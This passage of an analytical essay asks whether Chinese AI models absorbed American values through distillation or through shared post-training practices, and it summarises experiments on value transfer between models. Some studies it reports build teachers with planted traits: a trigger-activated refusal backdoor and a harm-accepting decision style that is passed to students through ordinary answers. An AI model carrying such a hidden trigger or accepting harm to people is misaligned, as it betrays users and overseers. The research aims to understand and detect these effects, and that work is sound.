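| Evangelical Protestants | 60% | 0.71 |
| Evangelical Protestants | 10% | 0.06 |

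Part of this comes from the scoring, which counts only the most probable answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a 60 percent probability on every question therefore counts as choosing it every time. When the researchers compared full probabilities instead, the amplification was smaller but still there.

Amplification also depended on the training method. On the covered questions, it averaged 13 to 17 points (on a scale of 100) after training on example answers alone, and 0 to 8 points when preference comparisons and then reinforcement learning followed. Of the 45 combinations of model, training method and pair of groups, 44 showed some amplification. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still leaned in the direction of their training set. The lean also spread to questions that the training had left out, but there it was weaker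 and stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70 percent of the answers.

These results matter for distilled data that contains a few opinions among many technical answers. When Liu and colleagues mixed in five general-knowledge questions for every question of opinion, the amplification persisted. A developer's set of a million replies from an American model might include only a few thousand about family or religion, but those could still shape the student's views on these subjects. That is an extrapolation, since the technical replies in such a set would outnumber the others by much more than five to one.

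### Opinions that pass through mathematics answers

For the distillation experiment, Liu and colleagues used the Llama-3.1-8B models as teachers. For each pair of groups and each training method, they picked one teacher that leaned towards each group. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets that contain no questions of opinion. WinoGrande involves choosing which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and professional knowledge, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems that need a written solution. The researchers then trained three small student models on the teachers' answers.

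The researchers measured the effect as a gap:

preference gap = agreement score of the first teacher's student − agreement score of the second teacher's student

If the teachers' opinions had no effect on the students, the gap would be zero on average. The table gives the average gaps in points out of 100, with the gap between the teachers themselves for comparison:

| Model | Developer | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other questions |
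|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (teachers) | Meta | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Allen Institute for AI | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Meta | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The average gap was positive for every student, set of task questions, pair of groups and method of training the teacher. So the teachers' opinions reached the students, including those from other developers, through answers about grammar and arithmetic. Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume task data from a language model is free of values.

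But the students' gaps are small, between 2 and 9 percent of the teachers' on the covered questions. Qwen3-1.7B, the only Chinese student with an American teacher, has the smallest gap. It is 1.5 points, which means the two versions of Qwen differ on one or two questions out of 100.

A gap this small could come partly from chance. When Liu and colleagues repeated the opinion training with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points. If a distilled student's score varied by 3 points from run to run, the gap between two students would vary by about 4 points, and the average of 45 such gaps (three pairs of groups, five training methods and three sets of task questions) would vary by about 0.6. Qwen's gap of 1.5 would be a little over twice that, and its gap of 1.0 on the other questions would be well within what chance produces. The positive averages across all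 three students are harder to attribute to chance.

The strength of the transfer also depended on how the teacher had acquired its opinions. Transfer was strongest from teachers trained on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, and weakest from those trained on example answers and then on preference comparisons, even though the researchers had picked teachers with similar agreement scores. Among the three pairs of groups, transfer was strongest for religion.

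Distillation hardly changed Qwen3-1.7B's opinions, but it made the model much worse at mathematics. Qwen solved 69 percent of the GSM8K problems before distillation and 30 percent afterwards, because the teachers, which had trained only on opinions, were worse at mathematics than it was.

Some of what the teachers passed on may have been a preference for certain option numbers rather than opinions. When the researchers showed the opinion-trained models the same options in reverse order, the link between the training mixture and the agreement score mostly reversed too, so the models had evidently learned to favour certain numbers as well as certain views. Evangelicals' majority answer, for example, had the higher number on 67 percent of the covered religion questions, so a model that tends to choose high numbers will look evangelical. The teachers also favoured certain numbers on WinoGrande,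 which has numbered options too. Two teachers that differed only in their opinion training could differ by as much as 65 points in how often they answered "1".

A student could copy that habit without learning any view on religion. Liu and colleagues point out that the opinions also passed to students through MMLU, where answers are letters, and GSM8K, where answers are written solutions, so option numbers can't be the whole explanation. But they don't report testing the students with the options reversed.

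### Two teachers, the same correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a much larger effect on a different value, how a model weighs a risk to people against its own goals. They made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by training it to finish 22 short sentences about decisions. One sentence is about a change with a two percent chance of injuring someone. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to go ahead.

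In ManagerBench, a model in charge of an operation must choose between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 51 percent of cases, the harm-accepting version in 25 percent, and the harm-avoiding version in 56 percent. Neither modified version was significantly better or worse than the original at answering science questions or following instructions.

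All three teachers then answered science and mathematics questions and wrote out their reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three had answered correctly, so that each student would learn from correct answers to the same questions. None of the answers concerned harm. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral.

To see whether another company's teachers would give the same result, Tang and Yen repeated the whole procedure with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table shows how often each student avoided harm, in percent:

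| Teacher family | Student | Before distillation | After the original teacher | After the harm-accepting teacher | After the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 46 | 31 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 45 | 28 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14 | 25 | 19 | 34 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 27 | 31 | 44 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 31 | 30 | 31 |
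| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14 | 11 | 10 | 16 |

With the Qwen teachers, every student model avoided harm more often when trained by the harm-avoiding version than when trained by the harm-accepting one. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 59 percent of the time with the harm-avoiding teacher and 31 percent with the harm-accepting one, and Granite did so 52 and 28 percent of the time. Granite's gap of about 23 points is three-quarters of the 31-point gap between the two teachers. In one test case, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5 percent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed the same advantages and risks, but the harm-accepting teacher's student chose the faster routes, noting that other companies had done the same, while the harm-avoiding teacher's student kept the safer ones.

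The published gaps are a little high because they come from the first of three training runs, which produced the largest gaps. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 28 points in the first run and 19 and 23 in the others, and Granite's was 23, 19 and 17. Both models' gaps were in the same direction in all three runs.

Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, but the effect appeared here even though Granite and Ministral don't share one with Qwen3-32B. The kind of training data may be one reason. Cloud and colleagues trained their students only on numbers, and in two of Liu and colleagues' three question sets, each answer was a single number or letter. Tang and Yen trained theirs on whole chains of reasoning. A teacher's way of weighing considerations may show even in how it reasons about physics, and a student model from another company could learn it from that reasoning.

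The effect was also narrow. On two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students of the three Qwen teachers did not rank in a consistent order. A student can therefore adopt its teacher's attitude to risk in business decisions without adopting the teacher's attitude to requests for dangerous help.

#### The Mistral teachers

The Mistral teachers passed on much less, although the two versions were 27 points apart on ManagerBench, nearly as far apart as the Qwen versions. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest gap, 13.5 points. Ministral's gap was 6 points, even though Mistral made both teacher and student, and Granite's three students hardly differed. Tang and Yen did not find out why the Mistral teachers had less influence.

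The direction of transfer matters for the inheritance hypothesis. Most of the strong results come from a Chinese teacher and students from other countries. In the only case with a Western teacher and a Chinese student, Mistral passed its leaning on to Qwen2.5-7B.

Unmodified teachers, which are closer to what a developer would use, can change a student's choices without making it more like the teacher. Qwen3-32B avoided harm more often than any of the three students, and all three moved 10 to 21 points towards it. This could be imitation, but training on careful, correct reasoning from any source might have had a similar effect. Distillation from the unmodified Mistral-Small moved Qwen2.5-7B away from its teacher. The student avoided harm in 35 percent of cases before distillation and 27 percent afterwards, compared with the teacher's 37 percent.

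### Two percent of the tokens

Tang and Yen then looked for the part of the answers that caused the effect. They gave both versions of the teacher the text of an answer up to a given point and recorded each version's most likely next token. A token is a divergence token if the version that wrote the answer would choose it at that point and the other would not. Suppose the harm-avoiding teacher wrote "the beam will hold" in a physics solution. If the harm-avoiding version predicts "hold" after "will" and the harm-accepting version predicts "bend", then "hold" is a divergence token.

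About 2 percent of the tokens in the answers were divergence tokens. They were mostly ordinary words, and the same word could be a divergence token in one place but not in another. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35 percent of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. A filter that removed certain words would therefore also remove them where they were not divergence tokens.

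The researchers retrained the students on the same answers, but without training them to predict the divergence tokens. As a control, they left out the same number of randomly chosen other positions. The table gives the gap, in points, between the students of the two Qwen teachers:

| Positions left out of training | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random positions | 27.1 | 26.1 |
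| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed 59 percent of Granite's gap and 29 percent of Qwen's, and the students answered the science questions about as well as before. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that the same step mostly stopped traits from transferring through number sequences. In ordinary answers, the other tokens evidently also pass on some of the teacher's leaning.

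A Chinese developer could not easily use this method to clean an American model's answers. Finding the divergence tokens requires a second version of the teacher with the opposite leaning and access to both versions' predictions, and an outside customer of Claude or GPT has neither.

#### Rewriting the answers

Any developer can paraphrase a teacher's answers before training a student on them. Tang and Yen had the undistilled version of each of the three student models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' answers, then trained students on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often than the harm-accepting teacher's.

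The model that rewrote the teacher's answers also influenced the student. Qwen2.5-7B became 14.5 points less likely to avoid harm than before distillation when Ministral, which rarely avoids harm, rewrote the original teacher's answers, and 18.6 points more likely when Granite rewrote them. By analogy, when the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers had GPT-4o mini translate o1's answers, the translation probably did not remove o1's leanings and may have added some of GPT-4o mini's.

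A teacher can influence a student without writing anything. In a further experiment, two students wrote their own answers and adjusted them according to the probability a Qwen teacher assigned to each token. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28 percent of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 36 percent with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33 and 43 percent. This loosely resembles using an American model as a grader, but a grader gives a mark for a whole answer, which contains much less information than a probability for every token.

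### Some traits pass and others don't

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two hidden properties of a teacher: knowledge of a test and a habit of refusing. They used Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models, and distilled each teacher only into students from its own family.

For the first property, they trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The teachers then answered ordinary questions unrelated to GPQA or produced number sequences, and students trained on the result. The students' average score on GPQA rose from 26 to 31 percent with the ordinary answers and to 29 percent with the numbers. The result for numbers is weak. The smallest student gained 3.5 points from the numbers of a teacher trained on GPQA, but also 2 points from those of a teacher that was not, and the 1.5-point difference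 is only three of the test's 198 questions. With the ordinary answers, the student of the GPQA-trained teacher gained 5 points and the other teacher's student gained nothing.

For the second property, the teachers learned to refuse any request that contained a certain trigger, such as the number 86465, and to behave normally otherwise. They refused almost every request with a trigger. Students that trained on the teachers' written answers refused fewer than 2 percent of these requests, no more often than before training. But the refusals did transfer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, and one Gemma student refused 85.5 percent of requests with one of the triggers.

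Mansurov and colleagues explain the difference by how much of a teacher's text each property affects. Knowledge of a subject slightly changes the teacher's word choice in many places, while the refusals leave almost no trace in answers without the trigger. The teacher's probabilities also reveal some of what it might have written but didn't.

A Chinese developer that buys answers from an American company mostly gets text. So the question is whether a model's moral values are more like the broad knowledge or the hidden refusals. A view on euthanasia looks more like the refusals, since it affects replies about dying and few others. A habit of spelling out who might get hurt, or of presenting both sides, could affect answers on many subjects, and might also change how a model rates euthanasia or corporal punishment.

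The other two experiments fit this reading, since partisan opinions passed weakly and an attitude to risk passed strongly. But the two studies also differed in the kind of answers, the teachers and the tests, so comparing them can't establish why some values passed more strongly than others. Mansurov and colleagues' model pairs also all came from one model family, and they ran most of their experiments only once.

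### From small students to DeepSeek and Kimi

The experiments show that premise 5 could be true, even for purely technical data and for students that don't share the teacher's base model. They provide much less evidence about how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teachers leanings and compared the students of two teachers that leaned in opposite directions. American and Chinese models differ much less on private morality than those teachers did. If Qwen already rated divorce much as GPT does because of the English web text it was trained on, training it on GPT's answers would change its ratings little, and a later survey could not show whether the values came from the web or from GPT.

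The students were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a single teacher supplied all their distillation data. A commercial model also trains on its developer's own examples, and perhaps on answers from several teachers. Tang and Yen found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's made a student more likely to avoid harm. A mixture of sources would probably dilute any one teacher's influence in the same way.

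The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Liu and colleagues and Tang and Yen both trained their students with LoRA. If their effects also depend on it, a developer that retrains all of its model's weights would see weaker effects. When Liu and colleagues trained all the weights in the direct opinion training, the amplification was somewhat stronger than with LoRA, but they did not repeat the distillation that way.

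#### What later training removes

After distillation, a developer usually trains its model further, which could overwrite whatever the teacher passed on. Tang and Yen gave the students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen teachers preference training on pairs of safer and less safe replies. All the students became more likely to avoid harm. The gap between the two Granite students shrank from 17 points to 7, but the gap between the two Qwen2.5-7B students shrank only from 15 to 13. Training the students instead on example answers about safety nearly closed the gaps, but it did so by making all of them avoid harm in fewer than 8 percent of cases. It also made them much worse at science.

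Liu and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the method. They began with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and tried to bring each back to 0.5:

- A second round of example answers worked for every version, with a mixture that was close to half Democratic and half Republican.
- Preference training on a balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started. Moving a strongly partisan one back to the middle took a clear majority of answers from the other party.
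- With preference training followed by reinforcement learning, four of the eleven versions never got back to 0.5, whatever the mixture.

They also tried to get the models to abandon their opinions, for instance by instructing them to ignore the question and give the other party's answer. Models that were neutral after the first stage and became Democratic later abandoned their opinions on 39 percent of questions, compared with 14 percent for models that were Democratic from the start. Opinions that a model acquires early in post-training seem to be harder to change than those it acquires late.

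Chinese rules cover Taiwan but not divorce, so later training to follow them would tend to remove any American leaning on politics that a model picked up from distilled answers, but not any leaning on private morality. The surveys show this pattern, but it would also appear if the leaning came from English web text.

### A survey before and after distillation

None of these experiments tested a Chinese model on a moral or cultural survey before and after training it on an American model's answers. Liu and colleagues came closest, because OpinionQA includes questions about family life and personal beliefs, and one of their students was Chinese. But they compared two distilled students with each other and did not score either before distillation. Their teachers also represented opposing groups of Americans, so the gap between the students can't show whether either became more American.

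Tang and Yen measured their student models before and after distillation, but they tested decisions about risk and used Chinese and French teachers. Lee and colleagues used a suitable pairing of an American teacher and a Chinese student, training a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers. However, they scored how closely the student's answers resembled GPT-4o's and did not test the student's positions on issues such as divorce or euthanasia.

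Part of such a test would need no new training. DeepSeek has published a version of Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's reasoning, and the original Llama is also public. Anyone could give both models the 19 World Values Survey items from Haslett and colleagues' study and compare their ratings. The teacher here is Chinese and the student American, the reverse of the hypothesis, but the comparison would show whether reasoning data from one country's model can shift the moral ratings of the other's at all.

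Testing whether distillation passes American values to Chinese models would take three copies of one Chinese base model. The first would train on an American model's mathematics solutions, the second on the same model's replies about family and work, and the third on a Chinese model's mathematics solutions. All three would then get the same post-training and the same survey. If the first and third copies gave the same ratings, technical distillation would be an unlikely source of American values in Chinese models. If only the second differed, the effect would depend on how much personal advice the developers had collected, which the public accusations barely cover.

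## The rival explanation: similar post-training in both countries

Chinese and American models could also give similar answers because developers in both countries train them to be useful, truthful and unlikely to hurt anyone. If that training produces the same moral profile wherever it happens, Chinese models need not have inherited their values from American text or American models. Premise 6, that nothing else explains the similarity better, would then be false.

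### From harmlessness to care

Haslett and colleagues set out a version of this argument for the MFQ-2:

1. Developers use reinforcement learning in post-training to fit a model to human preferences.
2. A standard aim of this training is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless.
3. Harm is the opposite of care, so a model that has learned to avoid harm will agree strongly with the questionnaire's statements about care.
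4. Americans rate care highest of the six moral concerns, and Chinese respondents do not.
5. Training for harmlessness therefore moves a model towards American answers, whoever does the training.

None of these steps requires English text or copying. If the argument is right, Chinese and American models should also rate care equally highly, and the study found no significant difference between their ratings (p = .45).

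But care accounts for only about a third of the lean on this questionnaire, so the rest must come from something else. Step 2 is also an assumption for Chinese companies, because Haslett and colleagues cite no Chinese developer's training guidelines. It is plausible, since the materials are easy to get. Anthropic has published HH-RLHF, a set of preference comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Peking University has published PKU-SafeRLHF, a set on safety.

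### Whose idea of harm

Similar post-training explains the World Values Survey results less well. Four items contributed most to the American lean there. Training for harmlessness and honesty could account for two of them, since corporal punishment hurts a child and claiming benefits one is not entitled to is dishonest. The other two, homosexuality and casual sex, are harder to explain this way, and they make up about half of the four items' contribution.

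Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is gay and that his parents want him to marry a woman. One reply encourages him to live openly, and the other advises him to marry and spare his parents the shame. Two raters can both follow the instruction to choose the less harmful reply and still disagree. One who thinks of harm as injury to a person will probably prefer the first, while one who also counts damage to the family may prefer the second.

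Haslett and colleagues acknowledge that harmlessness training may not explain the survey result and that, if it does, the training must rest on assumptions about what counts as harm. Even rating corporal punishment requires taking a side, because some people believe that it is good for children. Harmlessness training therefore explains tolerance of homosexuality only if it already uses a liberal definition of harm. If that definition came from American raters, guidelines or models, Chinese models inherited it after all.

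### Example answers set a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced when models acquire their stances during post-training. They trained four base models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and saved copies at regular intervals. They asked the copies 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each copy answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o estimated how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. On a sample of 100, its classifications had an agreement score of 92 percent with those of two of the researchers.

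The main measure was

drift magnitude = share of a stance after training − share of that stance before

The first stage of post-training, which trains the model on example answers, had large effects. WildChat, a set of conversations between real users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the smaller Llama's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of this change happened in the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and the share of supportive ones by 15.

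The models adopted the most common stance in their training data. Among examples that touched on the topics, 72.3 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive, although developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions. The Qwen models followed the same pattern, so Chinese and American base models moved in the same direction when trained on the same answers.

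The researchers then trained the models on preference comparisons, using three different methods. With the public set UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers changed by the following number of points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, but not all of them are small. One is an increase of 27 points, compared with 38 points from the first stage. All nine changes are towards support, which is the liberal position on these topics. Ordinary preference training may therefore push models in a liberal direction. It may also just make them more agreeable, since supportive answers tend to be more obliging, and we can't separate the two explanations using these three topics.

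The preference stage usually has less effect because the preferred and rejected replies in the public sets differ mostly in style, length or tone and seldom in stance. To test this, the researchers had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. Training the smaller Llama to prefer the supporting replies raised its support for immigration by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO. PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model, left that support unchanged.

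### The same method or the same answers

These results limit how much a shared post-training method can explain, because two developers can use the same method and get models with different stances if their example answers differ. For post-training to make Chinese and American models alike, developers in the two countries must train on similar answers, or on comparisons that favour similar answers.

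Models can give similar answers because their developers used the same public data. A Chinese developer that trains on WildChat is both following common practice and distilling GPT-3.5, so the rival explanation and premise 4 can describe the same event. The data may not need to be very one-sided to produce similar answers, since Liu and colleagues found that post-training amplifies the mixture of opinions in its data.

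Chinese staff could also write their own example answers to questions about marriage or illness, aim to be kind and careful, and independently arrive at much the same replies as their American counterparts. This is the only version of the explanation that involves no inheritance. It remains a conjecture because nobody has published a comparison of example answers written by Chinese and American staff.

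*Value Drifts* also leaves open how much pretraining contributes. It measures change from the base model, and the researchers deliberately did not study where the base model's stances came from.

### Base models and their trained versions

If post-training produces the American lean, a base model should lack it. Some evidence for this comes from politics. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) found that chat models lean left while their base versions are comparatively neutral.

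But a neutral score from a base model can be misleading, because base models often answer survey questions badly. One that picked numbers from 1 to 10 at random would average about 5.5 on every item and look moderate without having moderate opinions. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found that base models agreed less than any other type of model with value statements from all five countries it tested. Either poor test-taking or a lack of settled values would produce that result.

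For Chinese models, the most detailed comparison is in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, which put 242 World Values Survey items to 106 models and converted the answers into scores on ten basic values. The researchers then plotted the models on a two-dimensional map with the survey's human respondents and measured each model's distance from the human average. They conclude that post-training moves Qwen models almost directly towards the human average. The distances they publish are less tidy:

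| Model | Distance of the base model | Distance after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.3 | 5.7 |

Across all 18 pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models, post-training moved the model closer to the human average in nine and further away in nine, often by a large distance. Alibaba may have changed its post-training methods between generations, and distances on this kind of map are only a rough guide. The human average also covers people in many countries, so the comparison can't show whether post-training makes Qwen more American.

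### Near-identical answers from different developers

Models from different companies also resemble each other on requests that have nothing to do with morality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity. In their main comparison of 25 models, the average similarity for a pair of models ranged from .71 to .82.

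DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of .81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and .82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, so it was about as close to an American model as to a Chinese one. When the researchers asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Jiang and colleagues say the cause is unclear because companies do not disclose how they train their models. They suggest that developers in different regions may share data pipelines, or that synthetic data may have contaminated the training sets. Both suggestions are closer to inheritance than to independent post-training, but the researchers also mention that models may share alignment methods.

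The similarity scores need a baseline, because any two sensible descriptions of an iPhone case will have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. The median was .70 to .72, about the same as the lowest similarity between models in the original study by Jiang and colleagues. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs scored above .8, the original study's threshold for strong similarity.

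Some similarity remained after this correction, since the original study's pairs scored above .8 two to three times as often. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and a group of copywriters might also write many similar sentences about iPhone cases.

The remaining similarity is consistent with every explanation considered so far. It is also a similarity in phrasing and ideas, which may not extend to values. Two models can both often use rivers as metaphors and still give opposing answers about euthanasia.

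### A profile that belongs to no country

Post-training might give assistants their own character, which resembles that of Americans only on some questions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compares models with countries on ten values, and most models are further from even the closest country than the two most different countries are from each other (.484). Of 21 representative models, 11 also gave less varied answers than the people of any single country. The researchers attribute this to both pretraining data and the rewards used in post-training, which they think favour the values that people describe most positively.

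This kind of assistant profile could make models lean toward American values even if none of those values came from an American source. Suppose average approval of divorce is 4 out of 10 in China and 6 in the United States, and assistants everywhere rate it 9 because their training rewards sympathy for the person asking. The assistants would be closer to Americans than to Chinese people, and closer still to people in any country that averages 8. In *The Economist*'s survey, many models were similarly more extreme than the average person in every country.

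The distances may be somewhat inflated. The models answered each item in 625 invented situations, such as being under economic pressure, which the human respondents did not face. Five language models also voted on how to convert the answers into ten values, and decided, for example, that valuing friends counts towards both stimulation and conformity. The finding that models are more uniform than people is probably more reliable than the labels for what the models value.

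There is slight evidence of a common profile on China's official values too. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) tested four models, including the Chinese models Qwen 2.5 and InternLM3 and the French model Mistral, on the twelve core socialist values. When questioned in the same language, the models showed broadly similar patterns of support. Mistral supported most of the values more strongly than the other models did, and Qwen 2.5 supported them least.

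### Choosing Western values on purpose

Chinese companies might also choose liberal answers because they want to sell abroad. Haslett and colleagues say the liberal lean could be a conscious decision, but think standard methods and available data are more likely to have produced it.

The results so far give this explanation little support. A company that adapted its model for foreigners would have reason to do so mainly in foreign languages, yet Chinese models keep most of their American lean when they answer in Chinese. They also took Beijing's side on many political questions in English, and foreign customers are more likely to notice those answers than one about casual sex. But Chinese law could explain the political answers, and a company might find it easier to train one set of moral answers for all languages.

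A weaker form of deliberate choice is more plausible. A developer may notice that its model gives liberal answers on divorce and leave them unchanged because the rules do not cover the subject and users do not complain. That would explain why the lean persists but not how it arose.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions for certain models. The last column of the table gives the results so far. "Lean" means that a model's answers on private morality are closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's.

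| Test | English data | Distillation | Similar post-training | Deliberate choice | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese base models | Lean already present | Little lean, except from chatbot text on the web | Little or no lean | Little or no lean | Untested; some base models look politically neutral |
| Doubao (little sign of distillation) against Qwen and DeepSeek (much) | Similar lean | Weaker lean in Doubao | Similar lean | Depends on each company's market | Doubao differs from DeepSeek on one measure; lean untested |
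| Chinese models from before ChatGPT | Lean present | Little or no lean | Little or no lean | No clear prediction | Untested |
| Successive versions from one laboratory | Small changes, if the data mix is stable | A move towards the teacher once copying starts | Changes when the recipe does | Changes when the target market does | Large changes at DeepSeek; cause untested |
| Models trained mostly on Chinese text | Little or no lean | Lean, if the developer distils an American model | Lean present | Lean, if the company sells abroad | Untested |

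The test on base models would separate English data from the other three explanations, but not those three from one another. Comparing Doubao with the others is the best way to isolate distillation. Haslett and colleagues did not include Doubao. *Do LLMs Have Values?* did, and it also gives each model's distance from the average survey respondent across all ten values, where two people are .527 apart on average:

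| Model | Distance from the average respondent | Strongest values |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | .536 | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| DeepSeek | .920 | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
| Kimi K2 | .945 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | .952 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.079 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |

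DeepSeek's and Kimi's values are about as far from the average person's as GPT-4o's are, and Kimi's three strongest values are the same as GPT-3.5's, in the same order. Doubao's values are much closer to the average person's. Distillation would predict this pattern, which also fits Lee and colleagues' test of style, in which DeepSeek-V3 closely resembled GPT-4o and Doubao did not.

However, the result covers only one version of Doubao. Claude, an American model, is also close to the average respondent, so Doubao's position does not make it less American. The result suggests that DeepSeek and Kimi share something with GPT in particular, perhaps because they were trained on GPT's output or in a similar way.

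Changes between successive versions of a model are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular axis on *The Economist*'s map, and English data alone would explain that change only if DeepSeek had greatly altered its mix of text. But post-training may not explain all such changes. The four Qwen base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already differed before any post-training, with distances from the human average on the two-dimensional map ranging from 4.1 to 7.1.

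*Do LLMs Have Values?* includes a model from before ChatGPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, whose answers were much more scattered than those of GPT-5. GPT-2 is American, so it can't show whether early Chinese models leaned towards Americans, and models of that period may answer surveys too erratically to show any lean.

For the test on models trained mostly on Chinese text, researchers can't identify a suitable model from the technical reports, because the large Chinese developers do not publish the ratio of English to Chinese in their training data. Researchers would have to train a small model themselves and give it the same post-training as an otherwise identical model trained mostly on English.
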